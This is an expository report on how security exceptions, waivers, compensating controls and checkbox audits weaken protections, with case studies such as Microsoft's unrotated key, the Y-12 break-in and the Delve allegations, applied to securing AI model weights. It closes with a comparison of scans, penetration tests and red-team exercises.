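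Providers limit the damage from a stolen key by rotating keys, replacing them regularly and no longer accepting the old ones. Microsoft had created this key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It had automated rotation in its system for business customers, but staff still replaced consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. After a major cloud outage in 2021 that Microsoft linked to the manual process, it stopped rotating consumer keys. It planned to automate consumer key rotation too, but had not done so by the time of the attack, and it had no alerts to notify the responsible teams of the age of active keys.

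Microsoft's pause worked like an exception with no end date, whatever paperwork accompanied it, and kept the key valid for more than two years after its planned retirement. A pause of a few weeks would have been reasonable after the procedure caused an outage. The Cyber Safety Review Board found the decision to stop the procedure completely, together with the failure to prioritise automation, a troubling example of how Microsoft weighed security risks.

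The hackers could use a consumer key to read government email because Microsoft had published a shared list of keys for its consumer and business systems, and had not adequately updated the software that was supposed to distinguish between the two kinds of key. The key should have opened only consumer accounts, so someone assessing the pause in 2021 might reasonably have assumed that an old consumer key put only consumer email at risk.

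Rotation might not have kept the hackers out for good. Microsoft had worked through 46 hypotheses by the time the Board finished its review, but still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. If they had lasting access to the place where Microsoft kept its keys, they might have stolen the replacement too. Rotation would at least have forced them to steal again, with another chance of getting caught.

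An auditor who sampled key rotations in 2022 would have had none to examine, and would have found no deviations from a control worded "staff rotate keys on schedule unless management suspends rotation." The auditor would have found the problem by asking for the age of the oldest active key. The Board also found that the US government's compliance requirements did not consistently include sound key management practices, so an auditor working only from those requirements might not have asked.

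### An old test account outside the current rules

A company can also create an exception without deciding to, by tightening a rule for new systems and leaving the old ones alone. In late November 2023, hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service got into an old Microsoft test account that, according to Microsoft (2024), did not have multifactor authentication. They tried a few likely passwords on a small number of accounts and routed their traffic through home internet connections, which made the attack hard to notice.

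The hackers used the account, which was labelled as if it held little of value, to take over an old test application with elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. They then used the application to give themselves access to staff mailboxes. Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January and disclosed that the hackers had taken emails from senior leaders and from cybersecurity and legal staff (Microsoft, 2024). At that point it had found no evidence that they had reached source code or AI systems. Nearly two months later, it reported that they had also accessed some source code repositories and internal systems.

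Microsoft said that if the same team set up the test system today, mandatory policy would ensure that multifactor authentication was on. It did not say whether anyone had approved running the system without it. This matters to an auditor because an approved exception should be recorded in a register, while an old system that was never brought under a new rule may not be. If the control covers "all accounts created since 2022", an older account is not in the population the auditor tests.

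Microsoft promised to apply its current standards to its old systems immediately, even where this would disrupt existing business processes. Companies usually leave old systems alone to avoid such disruption, so this was a considerable concession. An AI developer faces the same choice if a test cluster it built two models ago can still read the storage that holds its new model.

### Substitutes for broken equipment at Y-12

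The best-documented failure of compensating controls occurred at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, which processes and stores uranium for American nuclear weapons. The site planned to spend about $150 million on security in the 2012 financial year. Early on 28 July 2012, three trespassers cut through three fences and defaced the building that holds highly enriched uranium. The guards saw them only after they had cut the fences. The U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach* (2012) found that a fixed camera covering that area had been out of service for about six months.

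The site's substitute for broken equipment was to send an officer to look whenever an alarm sounded. Alarms sounded that night, but nobody promptly sent an officer. One guard inside the building silenced an alarm without looking out. Another checked the area with a movable camera, which the rules did not allow for this purpose, and missed the trespassers although they were in the picture. The first officer to arrive noticed them only when they walked up to the car.

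Broken cameras made the site depend more on its guards, but several earlier decisions had weakened them as a substitute. Guards did not learn at the start of a shift which equipment was out of order. Under budget pressure, the security contractor had stopped nightly interior patrols and reduced the number of roving ones. A senior official thought that overuse of such substitutes, together with false alarms, might have made the guards complacent.

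The substitutes also removed the pressure to make repairs. Federal officials believed they could not require the contractor to fix equipment if the contractor had identified the fault and put a substitute in place. One official acknowledged that a substitute could become permanent because of cost. Y-12 rated its cameras "security significant", which allowed repairs to wait, whereas a sister site, Pantex, rated its own critical. Pantex also required federal approval for substitutes, and officials told the inspectors afterwards that Y-12 should have done the same. Within 24 hours of the break-in, Y-12 had reclassified its cameras as critical and started repairs, which suggests that the six-month delay was due more to priorities than to technical difficulty.

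Reports on the site had been favourable since at least 2010. Its quarterly reports relied on the contractors' self-assessments. An assessment in May 2012 indicated a high probability of detecting intruders, but it covered only the alarm system. When staff tested security equipment, they checked whether it was sending a signal but not whether all its features worked. One feature had failed at an unknown date. Had it worked, it would probably have revealed the trespassers as soon as they entered the security zone. The U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General also noted that managers received a daily list of all degraded equipment but never assessed the combined effect of the outages.

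### Small waivers that together open a path

An AI developer could make the same mistake with three waivers for one research server. In January, a manager lets staff log in without a second proof of identity because an old program does not support one, and notes that the server cannot send out large files. In April, another manager lifts the limit on outgoing data so that researchers can upload results, and notes that everyone on the server logs in with two proofs of identity. In June, a third manager lets a debugging program read the full weights, relying on both protections, which the earlier waivers removed.

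Each manager was reassured by a control that a colleague had waived or would soon waive. From June, a thief with one stolen password can log in, read the weights and send them out, even though all three waivers may be rated low risk and validly signed.

Checking every combination of waivers by hand is impractical, because forty open waivers form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. It is easier to start from each copy of the weights and trace the routes that lead to it with all the waivers in force.

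Small allowances can add up in the same way. To limit researchers' output, RAND suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte of results each per month and a firm cap on the number of accounts, for example 50. It also advises developers to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the file, because compressed or partial weights may still be useful. For a 1-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes, which would take one researcher more than eight years to extract, or two months for someone controlling all 50 accounts. If five researchers each got a temporary exception for 20 gigabytes, their accounts together could be used to take that much in one month.

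### Research that needs the full weights

Researchers will probably press hardest for exceptions. RAND concedes that many existing workflows break its SL3 rule that staff use the weights only through restricted software. Popular tools for debugging models and for interpretability research, which studies how models work internally, need access to all the weights.

A developer that adopted the SL3 list would have to rebuild these programs, move the work to an isolated room or limit how much data could leave the server. All of these take time and make research less convenient. Getting a waiver takes an afternoon, and the team can justify it by pointing to a rival's next release. Some of the research may be meant to make models safer, so the team can also argue for the waiver on security or safety grounds.

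At SL3, besides the 20 people who may make copies, RAND would allow up to 100 to run any code they like under an output limit and up to 50 to work with the weights directly on an isolated network. Permissions would lapse unless renewed. RAND expects better software for restricted access to ease much of the conflict between security and productivity. A waiver for a research program should therefore come with a budget and a date for replacing it, since the researchers otherwise have little reason to want the replacement.

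### Emergency access

When a system fails at night, a company may have only one engineer available to repair it, so many companies keep an emergency route that skips the normal approvals. RAND notes that such routes are common where several people must normally approve software changes.

An attacker can also cause the emergency. RAND describes an operation in which attackers disrupt an important service, expecting staff to bypass defences to restore it, for instance by connecting debugging equipment to a system that should stay isolated. A developer that treats outages as rare accidents will underestimate how often someone might use its emergency route.

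RAND's lists become stricter as the attackers become more capable. At SL3, two people must approve changes to sensitive code, and no one may bypass this rule, even by using a feature that forces a change through. At SL5, staff may never break security policy to repair a system, even one that is down. A lost key to the weights also cannot be recovered, so the data encrypted with it is lost forever. The developer can guard against this by keeping another copy under a different key, but that gives a thief another target.

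A less drastic step, which most developers could take, is to separate the power to restore a service from the power to export weights. An on-call engineer could restart machines or redirect customers to another data centre, but would still need a second person to make a new copy of the weights. Any use of emergency access should immediately alert someone else, and the access should expire automatically after a few hours. The auditor can then compare these uses with the record of outages. If staff used emergency access 30 times in a year with nine outages, the developer should explain the difference.

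### Why developers should still allow exceptions

Developers need to allow some exceptions because the people who write a control cannot foresee every situation. Microsoft's manual key rotation had contributed to one outage, and continuing it could have caused another. Even RAND's strict SL4 list, which normally allows only thoroughly reviewed programs to run on sensitive machines, permits an unreviewed one when "an important business need exists".

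A ban would also push some staff into unrecorded workarounds, like those of the nurses who scanned barcodes stuck to door frames. If an exception is recorded, the security team can watch the affected server more closely and close the gap later. If a third of all requests in the register concern the same approval rule, that rule probably needs redesigning.

These arguments are strong for narrow, short exceptions and much weaker for a standing waiver that nobody reconsiders. They also weaken as the possible loss grows. Since a developer cannot recall stolen weights, it would be reasonable to allow no exceptions to a few rules, such as the one that bars anyone acting alone from sending the weights outside the company.

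### What an auditor can ask for

The auditor should start with a full register of exceptions and check it against other evidence, because the most dangerous exceptions may be missing from it. Permission lists, firewall rules and the copying tool's settings all show departures from policy, and each departure should match an entry in the register. The auditor should also search the policies for words such as "unless" and "where practical".

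An auditor can check whether exceptions end by looking at the age of the oldest one, how many the developer has renewed more than once, and how many have expired on paper but are still in use. For each important exception, the auditor can also ask who approved it and whether that person's own project benefited.

A compensating control needs its own test, at least as demanding as the test of the control it replaces. At Y-12, an assessor could have set off an alarm beside the broken camera without warning the guards and timed their response. At the AI developer, the auditor can request that a dummy file be copied to an unfamiliar destination with only one approval and see whether anything stops it.

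The most informative figure is the number of people who can access the weights once all exceptions are counted. Suppose the fictional developer follows RAND's limit, under which at most 20 people can copy the weights and none can do so alone, but has granted three kinds of exception.

| Source of access | People who can copy the weights | People who can do so alone |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | 20 | 0 |
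| Waiver for the debugging program | 15 | 15 |
| Waiver for the new data centre | 6 | 6 |
| Emergency access | 8 | 8 |
| Total, counting each person once | 46 | 26 |

Three people appear under two of the exceptions, so the total is 46, not 49. The policy is accurate about the 20 people it covers, but 26 others can each take the weights without anyone's agreement, and so can a thief who steals any one of their logins. Software can recalculate both columns whenever a manager grants or renews a waiver. The developer can then refuse any request that would push the second column above a preset limit.

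## Compliance done to satisfy the assessor

Checkbox compliance means doing what satisfies the assessor, whether or not it reduces risk. An auditor will probably find something wrong if they ask for every exception, search storage for forgotten checkpoints, and submit a request to copy the weights with only one approval. The developer pays for the audit, and a bad result could delay a contract, so it may prefer an auditor who asks for less.

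Suppose a bank will not buy the fictional developer's service without a SOC 2 report. One audit firm quotes $60,000 and wants to interview the night shift. Another quotes $10,000, supplies ready-made policies and promises to take almost none of the engineers' time. The bank would accept either report, because its form for new suppliers has only one box for SOC 2. The developer could pick the cheaper firm without meaning to deceive anyone.

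### Who pays, who reads and what is cheap to check

The company under audit chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who finds more problems than competitors do risks losing clients. Companies also pay for their financial audits, but the PCAOB can inspect those audits afterwards and publish what it finds.

Software vendors have added to the pressure in SOC 2 work. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* reported that dozens now sell audit preparation tools, and that some promise a result in weeks or even hours. Most are not accounting firms and cannot sign a report, so some refer their customers to a network of accountants, often small firms. An accountant who gets most of their clients from one vendor has to please both the vendor and the client. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* lists arrangements that can threaten an accountant's independence,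 such as letting the vendor set the audit fee, fix the deadline or sit in on discussions with the client.

The tools do have a legitimate use, because software that reads settings directly from a client's systems gives better evidence than screenshots the client has picked.

Buyers may not object to a weak audit, even though it leaves them exposed. A bank with 500 suppliers would need a large team to read every report closely, and if 200 customers rely on the same report, each can hope that another has read it. An opinion piece in Corporate Compliance Insights, by a vendor's chief executive, describes buying teams that demand a SOC 2 report and move on once they have it. The law firm Jackson Lewis warned its clients against the same habit in *The Delve Scandal* (2026). This evidence is anecdotal, and some of it comes from people who sell alternatives. Buyers also have a reason to read more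 carefully, because liability for a flawed certification may fall on the companies that relied on it, as IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) noted.

Paperwork is also much quicker to check than results. An auditor can confirm in minutes that the two-approval policy exists. Comparing a year of approvals with the storage logs takes days, and finding out whether a criminal syndicate could reach the weights takes skilled people weeks or months. Serious thefts are rare and some go unnoticed, so a company will usually detect no serious theft in a given year, whether its audit was good or poor. This makes it hard for customers to learn from experience which auditors do the harder work.

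### Rules nobody follows and rules that do not help

Sociologists described this pattern long before SOC 2 existed. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because others expect them to, whether or not they make the work more efficient. A school or hospital without the expected offices and procedures looks illegitimate and may lose support. If the procedures get in the way, managers can keep them separate from daily work, avoid close inspection and trust that staff are doing their jobs. Meyer and Rowan called this decoupling.

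*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes two forms of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out, or routinely breaks it. In means-ends decoupling, the organisation carries out the policy faithfully, but the policy does little to achieve the goal that justified it.

At the fictional developer, the 12 copies that engineers made before the second approval are a small example of policy-practice decoupling. If the engineers always waited, but both approvers signed off without checking the destination, that would be means-ends decoupling. An auditor can find more of the late approvals by reading more records, but can't find careless approvals that way.

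Bromley and Powell argued that outside pressure for accountability makes it harder to ignore a policy openly, which makes means-ends decoupling more common. If this is right, stricter audits of the wrong thing could leave the weights no safer. The security team would spend additional hours collecting evidence for the auditor that it could have spent finding old checkpoints.

Power, a professor of accounting, explained in *The Audit Society* (1997) why auditors so often examine paperwork. Auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services, where quality is hard to measure. Auditors therefore tended to check the organisation's own systems for controlling quality, and organisations changed their work to make it easier to audit. Some audits had little connection to the actual work, while others came to dominate it.

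These authors studied organisations in general and did not measure how often security controls fail in this way. Researchers have since tested parts of the problem directly.

### A broken shop that passed its scan

Companies that handle card payments must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which the card companies' joint council maintains. Many online shops must also have an approved company scan their websites for weaknesses every three months. The shop chooses and pays the scanning company.

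In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman and colleagues (2019) tested how strict payment card scanning services are. They built an online shop in which they could switch 35 security flaws on and off, and submitted it to six services. None fully followed the PCI Security Standards Council's scanning guidelines, and the researchers obtained certificates for a shop that still had major vulnerabilities.

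They then wrote their own lightweight scanner and ran it on 1,203 real shopping sites. Of these, 86 per cent had at least one violation that should have disqualified them under the standard. The scan looked at each site only from outside, so it could not have found faults in internal systems, and a violation does not mean that a thief could have taken card numbers.

The experiment with the flawed shop is especially useful because the researchers knew that the shop should fail. An ordinary review of an auditor's files shows whether the auditor followed a procedure, but it cannot easily show how often the auditor passes a client who should fail. A government could test the assessors of AI developers in the same way, by building a small mock company whose copying tool accepts two approvals from one person and whose research server holds an unregistered checkpoint. It could then count how many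 assessors notice these flaws.

### Problems that remain under perfect compliance

A strict assessor does not help much if the standard has gaps. In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) examined American standards for protecting tax information, payment card data and the electricity grid. They looked for security problems that would remain if an organisation used each standard literally as a checklist and met every item.

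They identified 148 issues of varying severity. Experts at partner organisations that used the standards assessed 49 of them, confirmed that 36 were present in their own organisations, and thought another 10 could plausibly occur elsewhere. The share of real problems among all 148 could be lower, because the partners did not assess the other 99 and an issue is not the same as a successful attack.

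The researchers also found no clearly defined way to report a problem with a standard, and they had mixed success in getting the standards changed. A software company can usually fix a flaw with an update, but a gap in a standard affects every organisation that follows it until the next revision. RAND's lists for protecting model weights could have the same weakness if a law made them a fixed requirement, since a developer would then have little reason to do anything not on them.

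Some organisations do more than their standard demands. *Above and Beyond*, a later study by Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022), found that providers of essential services such as electricity and healthcare add their own security measures where they see gaps in the mandatory programmes. So an outsider can learn little from a completed checklist about whether a company did more than the standard required.

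### Training that everyone attends

Phishing messages trick people into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. Many security standards require companies to train staff against them, and attendance is easy to audit. A company could get a perfect result on an attendance test like Linford & Co's.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) measured whether such training works. The researchers sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation over eight months. They randomly assigned staff either to different kinds of training, which appeared when someone fell for a fake message, or to a group that got none.

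The trained staff failed only slightly less often. *Phishing Training Falls Short*, Witts's account of the researchers' conference talk, gives the reduction as 1.7 per cent, which is the percentage-point difference between the two groups' failure rates. The wording of the fake message mattered far more. According to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, fewer than 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a link about updating an email password, while more than 30 per cent clicked on one about holiday policy.

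The researchers also found no significant relationship between how recently someone had taken the organisation's compulsory annual course and how likely they were to fail. This is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, because the researchers did not decide when each person took the course.

The results come from one hospital system, and AI researchers may be better at spotting a fake login page. Still, an effect of this size would do little to protect the weights. Suppose 20 people can approve or make copies of them, and each has a 10 per cent chance of falling for a well-written message. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88 per cent. If training lowers each person's chance to 8.3 per cent, the chance that at least one falls for it is still 82 per cent.

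The researchers advised organisations to focus more on technical measures such as two-factor authentication and password managers that work only on the correct website, which make a click less likely to give the thief a usable login. Training is a clear case of means-ends decoupling, since staff can attend every session and the auditor can verify their attendance without attacks becoming much less likely to succeed.

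### Scores that companies give themselves

Checking takes even less effort if the company assesses itself. MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, had contracts with the US Army and Air Force that required all the controls in a NIST standard for protecting sensitive government information. In January 2021 it reported a score of 104 out of 110. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142.

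Under the Defense Department's scoring method, a company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each missing control, down to a minimum of −203. MORSECORP's score of −142 means it had lost 252 points. Since no control is worth more than five points, at least 51 of the 110 controls must have been missing or incomplete. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company admitted that these included controls whose absence could lead to significant exploitation of its network or to the theft of defence information.

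MORSECORP did not correct the score until June 2023, 11 months after the consultant's finding and three months after the government subpoenaed it. In March 2025 the company settled for $4.6 million. According to Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025), this was the first settlement under the False Claims Act, which penalises fraud against the government, based on a contractor's failure to update its own score after an outsider found a lower one.

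Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration* reported that the government learned of the problem from a lawsuit by the company's head of security. The False Claims Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, in this case $851,000. The head of security therefore had a financial reason to expose the false score, which the company had a commercial reason not to correct. One case cannot show how common inflated scores are, particularly because companies with accurate scores don't appear in settlements.

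The British evidence covers more organisations but is less directly comparable. Until 2023, the British government asked its departments to assess themselves against minimum security standards. From their answers, it estimated that 25 per cent of government organisations met the standards in 2022. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) describes these data as limited and subjective. In April 2023 the government introduced GovAssure, a scheme in which departments still assess themselves but independent reviewers verify the results.

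In the first year, 35 departments assessed 72 systems they considered critical, and reviewers examined 58 of them. The scheme found that several fundamental controls had low maturity across departments, including keeping track of equipment and software, monitoring for attacks and planning how to respond. Officials told ministers that the risk was "extremely high". The summary does not compare departments' scores with the reviewers' scores for the same systems, so it does not show how much departments had overrated themselves. The old estimate was also unfavourable, but the government could not tell which controls were failing from the answers it had spent years collecting.

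The government left outdated "legacy" systems out of GovAssure because many of the recommended controls would not apply to them. Departments reported at least 228 such systems in March 2024 and rated 63 of them as having both a high likelihood and a high impact of problems. An AI developer could similarly exclude an old test cluster from its audit because the cluster cannot run the new copying tool, even though it would be a thief's easiest way in.

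### The Delve allegations

Delve, an American start-up founded in 2023, sold software to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports and certificates under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. It promised to use AI to do in days what usually takes months, and investors valued it at $300 million.

In March 2026, DeepDelver, an anonymous group that describes itself as customers of Delve, alleged in *Delve* (2026) that much of this compliance was fake. The group had obtained a spreadsheet with links to hundreds of customers' audit reports. It counted 494 SOC 2 reports, of which 493 contained the same sentence about security software. It also claimed that all 259 Type 2 reports contained identical tests and conclusions, down to the same missing word.

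Identical tests and results would be more serious than shared descriptions, because many companies use similar cloud services and a template can reasonably describe them in the same words. According to DeepDelver, the auditor in all 259 Type 2 reports could not test the same four controls because nothing had happened that required their use. In every report, for example, the company had made no significant changes to staff or their responsibilities during the audit period. Even if each company had a 90 per cent chance of making no such change, the chance that all 259 made none would be 0.9^259, or about one in 700 billion.

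DeepDelver also alleged that some draft reports contained the auditor's conclusions before the customer had described its systems. The group also said that Delve gave customers ready-made board minutes and risk assessments to adopt as evidence, and that accounting firms signed the reports without doing the work. One customer's public security page allegedly listed protections before the customer had started on any of them.

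Delve's chief executive told customers by email that the allegations were false and that their reports were valid. The company later said that it had never signed an audit report and that independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final result (Infinity Compliance, 2026). According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Templates could explain similar descriptions, but not why 259 companies would have identical test results. An auditor's signature also does not show that the auditor tested anything. However, the chief executive described the leaked documents as drafts, and an auditor could have changed a draft before signing it.

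Some facts do not depend on the anonymous group's account. Delve's chief executive acknowledged that human error had made public a document with links to draft audit reports. TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* reported that Delve's chief operating officer confirmed the company had parted ways with Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had backed it. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, a critical article by a company that sells whistleblowing software, mentions a class action filed against Delve in California on 21 April. The lawsuit and the split with Y Combinator are signs of trouble, but they do not prove the allegations.

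Two of Delve's customers also had security incidents. TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM* (2026) reported that malware had hit LiteLLM, an AI software project displaying SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certifications obtained through Delve. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* confirmed that Delve had handled certifications for Context AI, where an incident led to a data breach at the web hosting company Vercel. Companies with careful auditors are attacked too, so these incidents are weak evidence about the quality of the reports.

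The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, announced that it was looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it did not name, and that it would act against members who had not followed professional standards. The inquiry does not establish that the allegations are true. In May 2026, the AICPA also changed its advice to the accountants who review one another's firms. According to *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (Journal of Accountancy, 2026), a reviewer who sees warning signs such as unreasonably short timelines may now select several SOC 2 reports, often about five, and compare them. If the firm has not adapted its work to each client, and the reports have identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests, the reviewer will likely class the work as failing professional standards.

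The AICPA's vice president for ethics and firm quality said that some firms rely too heavily on outside platforms. Auditors had complained about copied reports before the Delve allegations. One at the compliance firm Schellman said that some vendors' reports were "all exactly the same, with a different client logo on it". The profession therefore accepts that copied work is a problem, whatever the inquiry concludes about Delve.

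Such a practice can persist for years even under a public inspector. In 2024 the SEC, the American securities regulator, shut down the accounting firm BF Borgers, which it called a "sham audit mill". According to the SEC's order, staff had copied documents from earlier audits and changed the dates. The firm's deficient work went into more than 1,500 filings by public companies. An investor reading one report might not have noticed anything wrong, because the copying shows only when someone compares several files. A customer who receives a single SOC 2 report can't make that comparison either.

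### Evidence that basic certificates help

Some certificates still have value despite checkbox compliance. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, which the government launched in 2014, covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, limits on user access and protection against malicious software. To get the basic certificate, a company completes a questionnaire and an outside assessor reviews the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus also requires an assessor to test the company's systems.

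*Basic Cyber Hygiene* (Such et al., 2019) assessed whether the scheme's controls would protect small and medium-sized companies from 200 vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit over the internet. The controls fully or partly dealt with nearly all of them. The British government has reported that organisations with the controls make 92 per cent fewer cyber insurance claims.

The insurance broker Marsh McLennan (2023), in *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments*, compared companies' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Companies that had hardened their settings, such as by switching off services they did not need, were nearly six times less likely to have an incident. Multifactor authentication made a noticeable difference only if a company used it for all remote logins, administrator accounts and sensitive data. This fits the breach at Change Healthcare,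 where attackers got in through one server that lacked it.

Companies decide for themselves whether to seek a certificate, which makes the claims data hard to interpret. Suppose careful companies make one claim per 100 companies each year and careless ones make 12. If all the careful companies and none of the careless ones got certified, certified companies would have 92 per cent fewer claims even if the certificate had changed nothing. An insurer could still use the certificate to set prices, because certified companies would be the safer customers. But a government could not expect the same reduction from making every company get one.

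The true effect is probably between zero and 92 per cent. The findings of the study of 200 vulnerabilities do not depend on which companies choose to certify, and they give a clear reason why the controls should help. But the study measured technical weaknesses, not how often attackers succeed against companies whose staff forget updates or share passwords.

Researchers could learn more from companies that had to get certified. The British government has required Cyber Essentials for some of its contracts since 2014, so researchers could compare suppliers' incidents before and after the requirement applied, with similar companies as a control group. These suppliers would also be the most tempted to comply only to satisfy the assessor, so the comparison would separate the effect of a mandatory certificate from what careful companies achieve on their own.

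Even a large effect on insurance claims would not carry over directly to model weights. Many criminals attack thousands of companies and take whatever is easiest, so a company that updates its software promptly and configures it well may escape because others are weaker. A group that wants the weights of a particular model cannot get them from another company, so it will look for a different way in. Insurance data would also leave out any theft that nobody noticed.

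### What a certificate adds to the case for secure weights

Developers and their customers often call a SOC 2 report a certificate, but the AICPA does not consider it one, as Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* discusses. A company either has a certificate or lacks one, but most of the value of a SOC 2 report is in its description and test results, which a badge on a website leaves out.

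The value of a pass as evidence depends on how often poorly protected developers fail. Suppose half of all AI developers protect their weights well against a given class of attacker, and 95 per cent of these pass an assessment. The next table shows what someone could conclude from a pass, depending on how many poorly protected developers also pass.

| Poorly protected developers who pass | Chance that a developer with a pass is well protected |
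|---|---|
| 95% | 50% |
| 80% | 54% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 5% | 95% |

In the top row the certificate provides no evidence, because the chance is 50 per cent both before and after the assessment. These figures are invented, and nobody has published the real ones for SOC 2 reports on AI developers. According to DeepDelver, Delve told customers that none of them had ever failed an audit. A buyer should want to know how often an assessor's clients fail, or at least how often they have to fix something serious before they pass, even though a salesperson might present a record without failures as reassuring.

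A developer that has fixed problems during an audit could publish some of them without helping a thief. For example, it could disclose that the auditor found unregistered copies of old weights and that staff deleted them within a week. This would be better evidence than a clean certificate, since an auditor has to search storage to find such copies. Developers will be reluctant to disclose such findings as long as customers hold any finding against them and accept a rival's certificate without questions.

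Customers can change this incentive by asking questions that are hard to answer from a template. The bank in the example could ask the developer which systems holding weights the auditor examined, how the auditor knew the list of copies was complete, and which test came closest to failing. A developer that had a thorough audit can answer from the report and a short conversation with the auditor. If the auditor only read the policies and 25 approval records, the developer will have to say that nobody looked for copies outside the approval system.

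However, the bank mainly cares about its own data and may be satisfied once it knows that data is safe. A government, or an assessor that does not depend on the developer for its next contract, will have to ask questions on behalf of the people whom a stolen model could harm.

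## Testing controls by simulated attack

An assessor can get evidence that no template can supply by having skilled people attack the developer and seeing how far they get. Such tests directly measure how well the developer resists attack, but they vary greatly, and companies use their names loosely. A "penetration test" may mean that a program ran overnight or that six people spent three months trying to reach the weights.

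### Four kinds of test

| Test | Assumed attacker and starting access | Usual rules | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | No particular attacker; a program checks a list of machines, sometimes with a login | Find known flaws without using them | Number and severity of known flaws |
| Penetration test | A skilled outsider, or someone with an ordinary account, aiming at a named system | Days or weeks; staff often know; testers use a flaw to prove it is real | Which flaws let the testers in, and how far |
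| Red-team exercise | A described adversary, such as a criminal syndicate, with a goal such as taking the weights | Weeks or months; only a few insiders know; many routes allowed | Whether the team reaches its goal, how soon anyone notices, and what they do |
| Covert performance test | Someone trying one fixed trick against one control | Many unannounced repetitions | The share of attempts that the control stops |

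A scan can extend an audit to all 40 of the fictional developer's outward-facing servers in one night, but it only compares them with a list of known problems. It would not detect that an administrator can create a second account and use it to approve their own copy request.

A penetration tester would probably find a weakness in a tool for copying model weights if that tool was the target of the test. The tester also shows which of a scanner's many warnings matter by exploiting the weaknesses behind them. But a test of the copying tool would not cover a forgotten checkpoint on a research server, however skilled the tester is.

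The goal of a red-team exercise determines its scope. A team assigned to take the weights can ignore the copying tool and look for the checkpoint. It can also combine several small weaknesses, which is one reason such exercises find problems that audits of individual controls miss. The exercise also tests whether the developer's staff notice the intruders and how they respond.

The developer needs a few people who know about the exercise and can stop it or tell the security team whether an alarm comes from the testers or a real thief. A dummy file with the same size, location and permissions as the weights would be a sensible target, because a successful test on the real weights would leave another copy of the model on the testers' computers.

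### How often one control stops an attack

Covert performance tests can measure how often approvers refuse requests they should refuse, which approval records do not show. Suppose an assessor files 30 dummy copy requests over six months, each for a destination the developer does not own, and the approvers refuse 21. The observed refusal rate is 70 per cent, and the true rate probably lies between 51 and 85 per cent. The assessor could not have obtained this figure by reading the 400 genuine requests, because careful and careless approvals look the same in the records. The estimate may be too high, since an approver who has caught one dummy will look harder at the next request.

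The best-known results of this kind come from American airports. In June 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security got mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. If those attempts were typical, the screeners' true detection rate was very probably below 11 per cent. Later that year, the department's inspector general told Congress that the causes included equipment, procedures and human error. In 2017, ABC News, citing an unnamed source, reported a failure rate of around 80 per cent in a new round of tests. The department did not publish the detailed results, so it is hard to say how much screening had improved.

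A former head of the airport security agency had objected that such testers know its procedures better than any terrorist would. That is a fair reason not to treat 67 out of 70 as a real attacker's chance of getting through. The objection is weaker for an AI developer, where a thief may be an employee who files copy requests every week and so knows the procedures.

Weaknesses found by simulated attacks can also go unrepaired. GAO found in 2019 that the airport agency's own covert testers had submitted nine weaknesses for repair since 2015, and that the agency had formally resolved none of them by September 2018.

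### Red-team results at five American organisations

CISA, the American civilian cyber defence agency, uses its own red team to simulate attacks on organisations and occasionally publishes the results. Its public accounts cover four rounds of testing at five unnamed organisations.

| Organisation | How far the team got | What the defenders noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Large infrastructure operator, tested in 2022 | Main network, and workstations connected to its two target systems, but neither target | Almost nothing |
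| Federal agency, tested in 2023 | Main network, its most sensitive servers, and a partner organisation | Nothing during the attack phase |
| Infrastructure operator, results published in 2024 | Main network and some sensitive business systems | Much of the activity on Linux machines, little on Windows |
| Government-sector organisation, results published in 2026 | Main network, sensitive business systems and cloud accounts | Alerts arrived, but nobody acted on them |
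| Water utility, results published in 2026 | The same, after insiders gave the team a machine to start from | The first break-in, within minutes, and a later move towards the control network |

In all five, the testers took over the system that controls who may log in to the organisation's Windows computers. Most of the five had asked for the test, and CISA chooses which results to publish, so this is not a failure rate for American organisations. But CISA's 2024 account, *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, notes that gaining such access is not unusual in its exercises, and that few defenders can quickly secure and monitor this system.

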